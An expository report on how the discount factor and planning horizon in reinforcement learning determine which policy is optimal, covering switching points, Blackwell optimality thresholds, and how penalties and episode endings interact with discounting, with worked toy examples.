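# How the planning horizon and discount factor change what a reinforcement-learning agent learns to do

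## What the discount factor and the horizon do in a reinforcement-learning objective

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring in a high total of numerical rewards. A designer writes the reward: a point for a won game, say, or a small cost for every second that a lift passenger waits. But rewards arrive over time, and "a high total" is incomplete until somebody settles how much a late reward counts against an early one. Two settings do this. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. The horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards count in the objective. (The "time horizon" that evaluators use to measure how long a task an AI model can complete is a different quantity.)

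Papers often list the discount factor and horizon in a table of technical details, although both help define the agent's task. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, points out that the best behaviour is best only relative to some γ. If someone runs the same algorithm with two discount factors, it is unclear which result is better.

### A robot with two rounds

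Suppose a delivery robot stands at a depot. The left round pays 1 on the way out and nothing on the way back. The right round pays nothing on the way out and 2 on the way back. Each leg takes one step, and the robot then starts again from the depot, forever. (Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides, draws the same problem as a bare diagram of two loops.)

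This problem has three states: the depot, the left-hand stop and the right-hand stop. At the depot the robot can go left or right; at either stop it can only return. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. Here they are all 0 or 1, but if the robot had to turn back one time in ten on a road, the probabilities for that action would be 0.9 and 0.1. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. Some definitions of an MDP also include γ. Castro leaves it out but notes that many works include it. The choice matters because including γ makes it part of the task.

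A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, in each state. "Always go right" is one. The return is the sum of rewards, discounted or not, that the training set-up has the agent maximise, and the value of a policy in a state is the return to expect from that state onwards under that policy. Discounted values obey a recursion, the Bellman equation: the value of a state equals the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state, averaged over next states where chance plays a part. For "always right", starting at the depot, this gives

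V = 0 + γ(2 + γV), so V = 2γ/(1 − γ²).

The same steps give a value of 1/(1 − γ²) for "always left". At γ = 0.9, "always right" has a value of 9.47 and "always left" has a value of 5.26, so "always right" is better. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state.

### Three ways of adding up rewards

The discounted return weights each reward by how late it comes:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

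The total reward over T steps gives the first T rewards equal weight and ignores the rest:

G = r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(T−1)

The average reward, which needs no discount factor, is the long-run reward per step. It is defined as the limit, as T grows, of the expected total reward over T steps divided by T.

Over ten steps the robot collects 10 on the right and 5 on the left, and the average reward per step is 1 on the right and ½ on the left. Over a single step, however, it collects 0 on the right and 1 on the left, so which round is better depends on the objective. The discounted return can favour either round, depending on γ, as the next section shows.

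The three are closely related. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, explain that multiplying a policy's discounted value by 1 − γ and letting γ approach 1 gives its average reward. For the robot on the right round, the product is 2γ/(1 + γ), which is 0.947 at γ = 0.9, 0.995 at γ = 0.99, and 1 in the limit. However, no finite stretch of rewards affects the average, so a robot that wasted its first thousand steps would score as well as one that did not. In a task that ends for good, every policy has an average of zero, so the criterion cannot distinguish between them.

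*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a discount factor is common even when every episode (one complete run of the task) is sure to end. Later rewards then count for less, and no rewards count after the episode ends.

### How far ahead a given γ reaches

The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ). This sum is called the effective horizon and is roughly the number of steps that matter. With γ = 0.99, an agent that receives a reward of 1 on every step has a return of 100, the same as it would get over 100 steps without discounting. The half-life, the delay at which a reward's weight falls to one half, is ln 0.5 / ln γ.

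| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Weight falls to 10% after (steps) | Weight of a reward 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 22 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 229 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 2,301 | 0.90 |

The horizon depends on how far the discount factor γ is from 1. Knox observes that dividing 1 − γ by ten makes the horizon about ten times as long, so a small increase in γ, from 0.9 to 0.999, lengthens it about a hundredfold.

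Rewards beyond the effective horizon still affect the return. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, but about 37% of the total weight lies beyond it, and a reward at step 100 still outweighs an immediate reward one-third its size. Dewanto and Gallagher give a stricter measure. If no reward exceeds r_max in magnitude, everything after step τ adds at most γ^τ · r_max/(1 − γ) to the return. At γ = 0.99, this bound takes 459 steps to fall below 1% of the largest possible return, more than four times the effective horizon.

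### γ means nothing without the step length

These figures are in steps, which can last anywhere from a millisecond to a month. In automated driving, Knox notes, a step often lasts 100 milliseconds. With γ = 0.99, a reward's weight then halves in about 7 seconds and falls to a tenth after 22.9 seconds, and Knox says that events a minute away probably have a negligible effect on the values the agent learns. With γ = 0.9, the weight falls to a tenth after 2.19 seconds.

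*Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a paper on robotic manipulation, derives the conversion between step lengths from the assumption that an extra delay should reduce a reward's value by the same proportion whenever the delay begins. If D(t) is the weight of a reward after a delay t, this means that D(t + s) = D(t)·D(s). The only continuous functions that satisfy this equation and give no delay a weight above 1 have the form D(t) = e^(−λt), so the discount factor for a step of length h is γ = e^(−λh). When the step is halved, the new discount factor is the square root of the old one, so 0.99 at ten steps a second becomes about 0.995 at twenty.

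Doubling the control rate while leaving γ at 0.99 cuts the half-life from 7 seconds to 3.5, even if the reward is unchanged. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, describe how an agent with a fixed γ becomes more short-sighted in physical time as the steps shrink. They propose raising γ to the power of the step length and, where the reward is a rate per second, multiplying the reward by the step length.

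Engineers sometimes choose the physical horizon first and calculate γ from it. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode* (2026) sets γ = 1 − Δt/T_h, where Δt is the time between decisions and T_h is the window of time that should matter. This is a linear approximation to the exponential rule, and the two agree closely for short steps (halving the step raises a γ of 0.9 to 0.95 under the linear rule and to 0.949 under the exponential one). In one of the paper's set-ups, training went better with the linear rule than with a fixed γ. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports γ = 0.9993 with steps of 0.133 seconds for an agent that plays the video game Dota 2. Even with γ this close to 1, the paper gives the horizon as only 180 seconds, in games that can run to tens of thousands of steps.

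When continuous time is divided into steps, the usual formula for the return gives the first reward full weight, even though it arrives one step after the action. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) corrects this by multiplying the whole return by γ. If the step length and γ are fixed, this scales every return by the same factor, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

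Discounting is harder to define for lifts because the time between decisions varies. *Novel RL approach for efficient Elevator Group Control Systems* (2025) tries both discounting by elapsed time and applying γ once per decision, however long the gap. With γ = 0.99 per second, a 30-second gap multiplies the weight of later rewards by 0.74. With γ = 0.99 per decision, the same gap multiplies it by 0.99, and rewards after a slow action are discounted no more than rewards after a quick one. These are different objectives, and readers cannot tell from "γ = 0.99" alone which one the agent had.

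### Four readings of the discount factor

People have included γ in the reinforcement-learning objective for at least four reasons, only some of which relate to what anyone wants from the agent.

Economists interpret the discount factor γ as a time preference. A reward now is worth more than the same reward later, just as money loses value under inflation, and γ corresponds to an interest rate of (1 − γ)/γ per step. At γ = 0.99 the rate is about 1% per step, which is sensible if a step is a quarter of a year. At ten steps per second, the same γ would mean giving up about 400 units of reward a minute from now to get one unit immediately, which few stakeholders probably intended.

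γ can also be a chance of survival. Suppose that on every step the robot breaks down for good with probability 1 − γ, whatever it does. It collects the reward at step t only if it has lasted that long, which has probability γ^t, so its expected undiscounted total is exactly the discounted return. Its expected working life is 1/(1 − γ) steps, the effective horizon again. Dewanto and Gallagher, who go through this identity, add the condition on which it rests: the risk must not depend on the state or the action. For a machine that bad weather may destroy, this might do as an approximation. For a car it seems a poor one, since how the agent drives has a great deal to do with whether the drive ends early.

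Discounting is also mathematically convenient. In a task that never ends, both of the robot's rounds earn an infinite total, so we can't rank them by their totals. Any γ below 1 makes the sum finite. But 0.9 and 0.999 do this equally well, so the need for a finite sum doesn't help us choose between them.

The discount factor γ is also a tuning parameter. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that the task should ideally determine γ, but that in deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, training is generally more stable with γ below 1, even if the goal involves no discounting. *XQCfD* (2026) computes γ from the episode length T, not from a judgment about how much the future matters. It sets the effective horizon to one fifth of the episode and keeps γ between 0.95 and 0.995, so an episode of 500 steps gets 0.99. *AdaGamma*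 (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small network to learn a separate γ for every state, between 0.9 and 0.999.

In the first two readings, γ is part of the goal. Survival is a fact about the world rather than a preference, but it still belongs to the task, because a stakeholder who cares about the expected total and faces that constant risk should want that γ. In the other two readings, γ is part of the method, and Dewanto and Gallagher call this kind of discounting artificial. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction, treating γ as part of the problem when the objective is discounted and as a way to lower variance by giving up some accuracy when it is not.

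Even the reading of the discount factor as a time preference is less well supported than its long use suggests. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that nobody has established a fixed discount as a model of human preferences in general. He imagines a walker on three parallel cliff paths who can jump down a level but never climb back, and assigns a utility to each of seven routes. These utilities don't seem irrational, yet no three-state MDP with a fixed γ can reproduce them. At γ = 0.9, rewards that fit five of the routes put the other two in the wrong order, and Pitis proves that this reversal occurs at every γ below 1. He also shows that, for preferences satisfying his axioms, some fixed-γ MDP does match the utility of the *optimal* policy, so the problem is limited to how such an MDP values suboptimal policies.

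### What the stakeholder wants and what the algorithm maximises

The intended objective is the reward and time weighting that the stakeholder, the person or group whose wishes the agent is meant to serve, would use to judge its behaviour. The training discount factor is the γ in the learning algorithm. Knox draws nearly the same distinction between a "problem-side" and an "algorithmic" discount factor, and says that in the deep-learning papers he has seen, the algorithmic one never exceeds 0.999 and is usually at most 0.99.

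The discount factor used in training often differs from the one used in evaluation, for reasons of stability and speed that a later section explains. On the Atari games, a long-standing standard benchmark, researchers train with γ below 1 and then report undiscounted scores. Castro asks that papers state both values. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) is unusually open about its choice. Its goal is undiscounted success, but training with γ = 1 did markedly worse than training with 0.995 or 0.999, which gave similar results. The paper uses 0.999 because it is closer to the undiscounted goal.

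When a trained agent does something that nobody wanted, then, there are three places to look.

A reward function may favour the wrong behaviour. Knox gives a toy case in which a car earns 1 for each of four stretches of progress and loses 1 when it crashes. The drive that ends in a crash totals 3 and staying parked totals 0, so the reward favours the crash. Changing the discount factor doesn't fix this, because discounting shrinks the late penalty more than the early gains. According to the slides, seven of nine published reward functions for automated driving ranked a drive that ends in a crash above staying parked.

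Alternatively, the reward may be right and the time weighting wrong. Suppose the robot's owner wants the most income per step over the long run. The payments of 1 and 2 correctly represent that goal, but with γ = 0.4 the optimal policy still goes left, so more training would only make the robot more likely to go left.

The learning may also have fallen short, so that the agent's policy is not optimal even for the objective it had. Tallec and colleagues give a clear example. When time steps are very short, a single action barely changes the return, so small errors in the estimates outweigh the differences between actions. Standard Q-learning, which ranks actions by their estimated returns, then fails even if γ has been correctly converted for the step length.

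These causes are easy to tell apart in a problem small enough to solve exactly, because one can compute the optimal policy for the given reward and γ and check whether it is already the unwanted one. They are harder to tell apart in large problems, partly because designers deliberately lower γ to make learning easier, accepting some error from the second cause, wrong time weighting, to reduce error from the third. The rest of this report is about the second cause, where the reward itself may be good.

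## How the optimal policy switches as the discount factor changes

For the delivery robot, "always right" has a value of 2γ/(1 − γ²) and "always left" has a value of 1/(1 − γ²). The denominators are the same, so "always right" is better exactly when 2γ is greater than 1. With the same roads and payments, the optimal policy is therefore "always left" when γ is below ½ and "always right" when γ is above ½, and the two tie at ½. A value of γ at which the optimal policy changes is called a switching point.

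### One unit now or two units later

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, use a slower version of the same problem. From one state an agent can go left for an immediate reward of 1, or right for a reward of 2 that comes after five time steps. Either way it returns to the same choice. Suppose that both loops take five steps and that the 2 arrives on the fifth. The first reward has a weight of 1 and the fifth has a weight of γ⁴, so the two policies have the values

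left: 1/(1 − γ⁵)

right: 2γ⁴/(1 − γ⁵)

and right is better when 2γ⁴ > 1, which means γ above 0.841. If both loops took six steps and the 2 came on the sixth, the switching point would be 0.871. With a delay of 100 steps it would be 0.993, and with 1,000 steps 0.9993.

The lengths of the loops matter as well as the delay, because the agent chooses again as soon as it gets back. If the left loop took two steps and the right loop still took five, left would earn 1 every two steps and right would earn 2 every five. No γ below 1 would then make right the better choice.

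For algorithms that pick whichever action has the highest discounted value, Naik and colleagues conclude, γ changes the problem that the algorithm solves. (This is part of a wider case against discounting in tasks that never end.)

*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a similar fork with a larger reward. The left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately, and the right branch leads to a reward with a discounted value of 200γ⁴. The paper puts the switch at γ = 0.5, but its own table, which goes up in steps of 0.1, already has the right branch ahead there, by 12.5 to 10. Solving 200γ⁴ = 10 puts the switch at 0.473. The error is harmless here, but it shows that a coarse sweep over γ gives the optimal policy only at the values tested, not where it switches between them.

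### Preferences that reverse twice

In these examples, a low γ favours the early reward, a high γ favours the late one, and the optimal policy switches once as γ rises. But raising γ does not always make the agent more patient, as a second fork from Samiei and colleagues, the hazard fork, shows.

The left branch again gives a reward of 10 immediately. The right branch gives rewards of 0, 50 and −50 on its first three steps, so its value is 50γ − 50γ². This exceeds 10 only when γ is between 0.276 and 0.724, the roots of γ² − γ + 0.2 = 0.

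| γ | Left | Gain of 50, discounted | Loss of 50, discounted | Right | Optimal branch | Its undiscounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 8 | left | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 | right | 0 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 40 | 32 | 8 | left | 10 |

At γ = 0.2, the gain is too far away to add much to the discounted return. At γ = 0.5, it adds a good deal, while the loss one step later is weighted only half as heavily as the gain. At γ = 0.8, the gain and the loss nearly cancel.

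If the stakeholder weights all rewards equally, the right branch is worth 0 and the left branch 10. An agent with γ = 0.2 chooses the left branch, as the stakeholder wants, but only because it gives so little weight to the rewards on the right. Raising γ to 0.5 brings the training objective closer to the intended one but makes the behaviour worse. Moving γ part of the way towards its intended value can therefore do harm, even when moving it all the way would help. An engineer who tested only 0.2 and 0.8 would find the same policy at both values and might wrongly conclude that γ makes no difference in between.

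The difference between two branches' discounted returns is a polynomial in the discount factor, and its coefficients are the step-by-step differences in reward. By Descartes' rule of signs, a polynomial has no more positive roots than its coefficients have sign changes, so the preferred branch can switch at most that many times. In the problem from Naik and colleagues, right minus left gives −1, 0, 0, 0, +2, which changes sign once. In the hazard fork, the differences are −10, +50, −50, which change sign twice. A choice between less now and more later can therefore reverse at most once. A second reversal requires the advantage to shift back at a later step, as it does when a cost follows the gain.

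There is no general limit on the number of reversals. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, prove that for any even number of discount factors anywhere between 0 and 1, some MDP has two policies whose ranking reverses at exactly those values. In their construction, one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. The other gives a series of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, so its value is the polynomial r₀ + r₁γ + r₂γ² + …. They choose the rewards so that this value passes through 1 at each of the given discount factors.

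Rewards of about 0.90, 1.04, −3.65, 5.21 and −2.60 make the optimal action switch at discount factors of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. These rewards look contrived, and between 0.2 and 0.8 the two actions differ in value by less than half a percent (larger rewards would widen the gap). But the problem has only one decision with two options, so the optimal policy can reverse several times even in a simple environment if gains and losses alternate over time.

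### Why the number of switching points is finite

However many reversals a problem has, the number is finite if the problem has finitely many states and actions.

At every γ, at least one optimal policy is deterministic and doesn't change over time, meaning that it always takes the same action in a given state. The search for an optimal policy can therefore be limited to policies of this kind. With ten states and three actions in each, this leaves a finite set of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, policies.

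Next, fix one policy from the list. The Bellman equation gives one linear equation per state. If V is the list of state values, r the list of expected rewards and P the table of transition probabilities under the policy, then V = r + γPV, or

(I − γP)V = r,

where I is the identity matrix. Cramer's rule solves such a system by giving each unknown as one determinant divided by another. Here both determinants are polynomials in γ, so each state's value is a rational function of γ, a ratio of two polynomials. The robot's 2γ/(1 − γ²) is one.

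The difference between two policies' values in a given state is then also a rational function, and it is zero only where its numerator is zero. Unless the two values agree at every γ, the numerator has no more roots than its degree, which Grand-Clément and Petrik give as 2n − 1 for a problem with n states. There are finitely many pairs of policies and finitely many states, so there are finitely many crossings in all, and the optimal policy can change only at one of them.

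The range of discount factors from 0 to 1 therefore splits into finitely many intervals, and a single policy is optimal throughout each one. An existing algorithm finds these intervals by treating the MDP as a linear programme with a varying discount factor. Grand-Clément and Petrik know of no bound on its running time and no public implementation.

The argument depends on both the finite list of policies and the form of the objective. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, study objectives that account for risk by applying an exponential to the discounted sum of rewards before taking the expectation. Discounting shrinks later rewards and their risks, so the best rule at step 100 may be less cautious than the best rule at step 1. The optimal policy therefore usually changes over time, and there are infinitely many such policies. A weaker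 result holds for problems in which every state can lead to every other in one step. For any given step, if the discount factor is close enough to 1, the decision rule the agent uses at that step would be optimal for the long-run risk-sensitive average if applied forever. Pitera and Stettner also note that counterexamples exist when the number of states is infinite, unless there are further assumptions about how the states mix.

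### What the jump costs

The optimal value at each γ is the largest of finitely many continuous curves, so it changes continuously with γ, with a bend at each switching point. The optimal policy changes abruptly there, because the agent can switch from going left every time to going right every time without passing through anything in between. Here is how this looks in the problem from Naik and colleagues, with loops of five steps.

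| γ | Value of left | Value of right | Optimal policy | Its average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.487 | 1.218 | left | 0.2 |
| 0.84 | 1.719 | 1.712 | left | 0.2 |
| 0.85 | 1.798 | 1.877 | right | 0.4 |
| 0.90 | 2.442 | 3.204 | right | 0.4 |

At γ = 0.84 the two policies differ by less than half a percent on the training objective, but one earns twice as much reward per step over the long run. Raising γ to 0.85 switches the agent to that better policy, and the doubling can't be predicted from the discounted values. Close to a switching point, a small error in the agent's estimates is also enough to make it choose the other policy.

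The loss can be much larger than a factor of two. If the two loops are still equal in length but the late reward is 50 steps away, its weight at γ = 0.9 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. On every round, the optimal policy therefore chooses an immediate reward of 1 over any late reward smaller than 194. The stakeholder can lose more than 99% of the available income, and the loss grows without bound as the delay gets longer.

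The opposite error is also possible. If the stakeholder's discount factor is 0.8 per step, for example because the machine has a one-in-five chance of breaking down on each step, then going left is optimal. An agent trained with γ = 0.99 goes right instead, which reduces the value by the stakeholder's measure from 1.487 to 1.218, a loss of 18%.

If no switching point lies between the training discount factor and the intended one, the same policy is optimal for both, however far apart they are. In the five-step problem, the optimal policy is the same at 0.9 and 0.999, but it changes between 0.84 and 0.85.

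### Blackwell optimality

If there are finitely many switching points, the optimal policy stays the same for all discount factors between the largest switching point and 1.

A policy that is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1 is called Blackwell optimal, after the statistician David Blackwell, who proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has such a policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik outline the proof, which needs little beyond the rational functions above. For each pair of policies and each starting state, they take the largest γ below 1 at which the two values cross, leaving out pairs whose values are identical. There are finitely many of these crossings, so the largest is still below 1. Between that crossing and 1, no difference in value between two policies changes sign, so a policy that is optimal at one discount factor in that range is optimal throughout it.

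Blackwell-optimal policies also have the highest possible average reward. The converse fails, because the average ignores when rewards come. Schneckenreither (2020), in *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, has an example with two loops. One yields the rewards 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, and the other yields 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on. Both average 1 per step, so by that criterion they are equally good. Their discounted values are

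2/(1 − γ²) = 1/(1 − γ) + 1/(1 + γ)

2γ/(1 − γ²) = 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 + γ).

The first term on the right-hand side is the average reward, 1, times the effective horizon, and is the same for both loops. As γ approaches 1, the second term approaches +½ for the first loop and −½ for the other. This limit is the policy's bias, which measures how far its early rewards put it ahead of or behind its long-run average. The first loop is better at every γ below 1, so it alone is Blackwell optimal.

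Near γ = 1, a policy's discounted value is the sum of a term for its average reward, a term for its bias, and further terms that vanish as γ approaches 1. Blackwell optimality ranks policies by average reward, breaking ties by bias and then by the later terms in order. It therefore penalizes wasted early steps, which the average alone does not.

Finding a Blackwell-optimal policy with ordinary discounted methods requires knowing how high γ must be. The Blackwell threshold is the smallest discount factor above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. It is ½ for the delivery robot, 0.724 for the hazard fork and 0.841 for the five-step loops.

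It is easy to confuse this with the point from which one particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik show the difference with a choice between three actions, whose values are

a₁: 1

a₂: 6γ − 8γ²

a₃: (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ².

Action a₂ beats a₁ when γ is between ¼ and ½. From ½ upwards a₁ is always optimal, and it is the only Blackwell-optimal action. But the curve for a₃ rises to exactly 1 at γ = ¾, where it touches the line for a₁, and then falls again. Solving the problem at γ = ¾ could therefore return a₃, so the Blackwell threshold is ¾. Grand-Clément and Petrik say the literature has often overlooked the distinction between this threshold and the point from which a₁ stays optimal, and they cite the survey by Dewanto and Gallagher as an example.

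### No fixed discount factor is safe for every problem

Every finite MDP has a Blackwell threshold below 1, but no single γ below 1, not even 0.9999, is above the threshold of every MDP. This is because lengthening the delay in the five-step loops moves the switching point arbitrarily close to 1. Even with a delay of one step, a choice between a reward of 1 now and 1.001 on the next step has a switching point at 1/1.001, or about 0.999, and bringing the two rewards closer together pushes it higher.

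When transitions are random, the threshold can get extremely close to 1 even in a very small problem. *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) uses a chain of n states to show this. The paper minimises costs, so the signs here are reversed.

In the starting state, the agent can wait, which gives a reward of 0 and leaves it there, or make an attempt, which gives a reward of −(2W − 1). An attempt moves it to the second state with probability 1/M and otherwise leaves it at the start. From each later state before the last, it moves to the next state with probability 1/M and otherwise returns to the start. The last state gives a reward of 1 per step forever.

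Take n = 5, M = 10 and W = 2. An attempt costs 3, and the agent needs four successive one-in-ten moves to reach the end, so an attempt succeeds with probability 1/10,000. At the switching point, being at the start is worth 0 whether the agent waits or tries. A failed attempt therefore costs the 3 and nothing more. A successful one reaches the last state four steps later, and from there the rewards are worth 1/(1 − γ). Setting the cost equal to the expected gain gives

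3 = γ⁴ / (10,000 · (1 − γ)),

and so γ ≈ 0.99997. The effective horizon at that point is about 30,000 steps, in a problem with five states and one decision.

Below the threshold, the optimal policy is to wait forever and earn nothing. Above it, the optimal policy is to keep trying until the agent gets through, after which it earns 1 on every step. At γ = 0.9999, a discount factor most practitioners would consider very high, always trying has a value of about −9,500, while waiting has a value of 0. At γ = 0.99999, always trying has a value of about 63,000. The two policies differ substantially in average reward, which is 0 for waiting and 1 for always trying.

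Each additional state in the chain multiplies the required horizon by M. With the same M and W, the threshold for a four-state chain is 0.9997, higher than any training discount factor Knox found in deep-learning papers.

Whether the agent should keep trying depends on how long its owner is willing to wait. On average, it makes 10,000 attempts over about 11,000 steps, loses 30,000 units of reward in total, and then needs another 30,000 steps to recover them. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, the owner breaks even after a little over an hour and would probably want the agent to persist. If a step lasts a day, breaking even takes 112 years. The Blackwell-optimal policy is the same in both cases because the criterion doesn't account for the owner's willingness to wait. A discount factor above the threshold is therefore safe only if the intended objective also gives that much weight to distant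 rewards.

### How close to 1 the threshold can get

Although no γ works for all problems, one can find a γ that works for all problems of a given size. This takes some assumptions about the numbers in the problem. Otherwise two rewards could be as close together as one likes, as with 1 and 1.001, and there would be no bound. Allamigeon and colleagues assume that there are n states, that rewards are whole numbers no larger than W in magnitude, and that all transition probabilities are fractions with the common denominator M. (The chain fits this description. Its rewards are −3, 0 and 1, and adding 1 to every reward, which changes no ranking in a process that never ends, turns them into −2, 1 and 2.)

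The paper uses the economists' interest rate, ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, instead of γ. When γ is close to 1, ρ is close to 0, and 1/ρ is the effective horizon minus one. An upper bound on 1/ρ at the Blackwell threshold therefore gives a level of patience above which any optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal.

Allamigeon and colleagues derive the bound by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. This is enough because any policy that isn't optimal can be improved by changing its action in just one state, so the last switching point must be a crossing between two policies that differ in one state. Each such crossing is a root of a polynomial in ρ with whole-number coefficients and degree at most n − 1. By a result of Cauchy's, if no coefficient is larger than H in magnitude, no positive root is smaller than 1/(2H). They then bound H by 2W·M^(n−1) times a binomial coefficient.

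| Problems covered | What Allamigeon and colleagues prove about 1/ρ at the Blackwell threshold |
|---|---|
| All finite MDPs that meet the assumptions | never more than 4W · M^(n−1) · C(n+1, ⌊(n+1)/2⌋) |
| MDPs with chance in the transitions | at least (2W − 1) · M^(n−1) in the worst case |
| Deterministic MDPs, with W fixed | never more than about exp(c · √n · log n), for some constant c |
| Deterministic MDPs | more than W · exp(c′ · (n log n)^(1/3)) in some problem, for some constant c′ and infinitely many n |

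C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The upper bounds also apply to two-player games in which the players have opposed interests and each state belongs to one player.

For problems with the chain's parameters, the general upper bound is 1.6 million steps, while the chain itself takes 30,000. The two bounds grow in the same way with M and differ mainly by the binomial coefficient, which roughly doubles with each extra state. Allamigeon and colleagues call closing this gap an important open problem.

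This is a very large improvement on earlier work. Grand-Clément and Petrik had compared all pairs of policies and used a separation result that holds for any two roots of any polynomial. For the chain's parameters, their formula requires a γ within about 10⁻¹⁴⁴ of 1. In double-precision arithmetic, the closest number below 1 is about 10⁻¹⁶ away, so a computer would store that γ as 1.

When transitions are deterministic, the threshold can still approach 1 faster than any power of n, but much more slowly than in the chain. A lower discount factor is enough if only the average reward matters, not the later tie-breaks. For deterministic problems with at least five states, Allamigeon and colleagues show that any policy that is optimal for a discount factor with 1/ρ above 4W · C(n+1, 3) has the highest average reward. This bound grows only with the cube of n. The five-step loops have nine states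 and a largest reward of 2, so the guarantee holds when 1/ρ is above 960, although the true switching point is at 1/ρ = 5.3. These bounds cover the worst case, and an individual problem can need a much lower discount factor.

The bounds are hard to use for an agent that learns by trial and error, because calculating them requires n, W and M, and such an agent starts out without the transition probabilities. If its designers estimate these as the fraction of times that each move led to each outcome, M is the number of observations. With five states, going from 10 observations per action to 1,000 raises the bound from 1.6 million steps to 160 trillion, even though the environment hasn't changed and the estimates have become more accurate.

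Naik and colleagues note more generally that the critical discount factor depends on how long actions take to affect the rewards, which nobody knows beforehand in a new problem. Setting γ very high to be safe makes learning take more work. Allamigeon and colleagues cite model-free methods for which the work grows roughly as the cube of the effective horizon. At that rate, going from γ = 0.99 to the chain's threshold multiplies the work by about 27 million.

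## How penalties, bonuses and episode endings interact with discounting

The delivery robot's rounds never end, whichever way it goes. In many other tasks, the agent can end the episode by reaching a goal, crashing or losing the game. It collects no rewards after that, so the value of ending the episode is zero from that point. Whether ending is better than continuing depends on γ and the rewards the agent would collect if it continued.

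### A goal that costs too much to reach

*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot on a line of six positions, numbered 0 to 5. The robot starts at 0 and its goal is 5. On each step it moves one position left or right, and a step from position x has a cost of x + 1. Moving left from 0 leaves it at 0. The robot stops at the goal and incurs no further cost.

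Walking straight to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Staying at the start costs 1 per step forever, which without discounting is infinitely worse. With discounting, the two costs are

stay: 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

goal: 1 + 2γ + 3γ² + 4γ³ + 5γ⁴.

At γ = 0.9, the discounted return is −10 for staying at the start forever and −11.4 for going to the goal, so the optimal policy is to stay. At γ = 0.95, the returns are −20 and −13.1, so the optimal policy is to go. The optimal policy changes at a γ of about 0.916.

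Whether the robot reaches the goal also depends on where it starts. At γ = 0.9, a robot that starts at position 2 gets a discounted return of −10.65 by finishing and −12.9 by going back to 0 and staying there, so it walks to the goal. If it starts at 0 or 1, it never reaches the goal. An engineer who tested the policy only from the middle of the line would miss this failure.

This failure depends on the later steps having larger penalties than the early ones. If every step had a penalty of 1, the discounted penalty for walking to the goal would be 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴. These are the first five terms of the endless sum, so reaching the goal would give a smaller total penalty at every γ.

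Georgiev and colleagues prove a general version in their Proposition 3. If one policy reaches the goal at a finite cost and another goes round in a loop, then for some cost function and some discount factor, the discounted-optimal policy never reaches the goal, so its undiscounted cost is infinite. The failure is therefore possible in almost any layout, but it may not happen with the costs a designer actually has. They accept that a careful choice of γ could prevent it, but they would rather drop discounting and minimise what they call "truecost", a physical quantity such as time, energy or money.

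They also discuss the average cost per step, with the robot returning to the start each time it arrives. Under that criterion alone, the robot on the line would still stay at the start, because staying costs 1 per step and a round trip costs 15 over six steps (five moves and the return), or 2.5 per step. By their condition, the robot would go only if the designer added a bonus of more than 9 for each arrival.

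### A crash that costs too little

The opposite mistake is to end an episode that should continue. Suppose a vehicle is stuck behind an obstacle that will never move. The agent receives a penalty of 1 for each step it waits and a penalty of 20 for driving into the obstacle, which ends the episode. The total discounted penalty for waiting forever is 1/(1 − γ), so the optimal policy is to wait when γ is below 0.95 and to crash when it is above, which means the more far-sighted agent behaves worse.

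| γ | Cost of 1 per step forever | Walking to the goal on the line | Optimal on the line | Crashing the vehicle | Optimal for the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 11.4 | stay | 20 | wait |
| 0.93 | 14.3 | 12.4 | walk to the goal | 20 | wait |
| 0.95 | 20 | 13.1 | walk to the goal | 20 | tie |
| 0.99 | 100 | 14.6 | walk to the goal | 20 | crash |

In both problems, the agent compares an endless penalty of 1 per step with the penalty for getting to an ending, and raising γ makes the endless penalty's total larger. The stakeholder wants the ending in the line problem but not in the vehicle problem.

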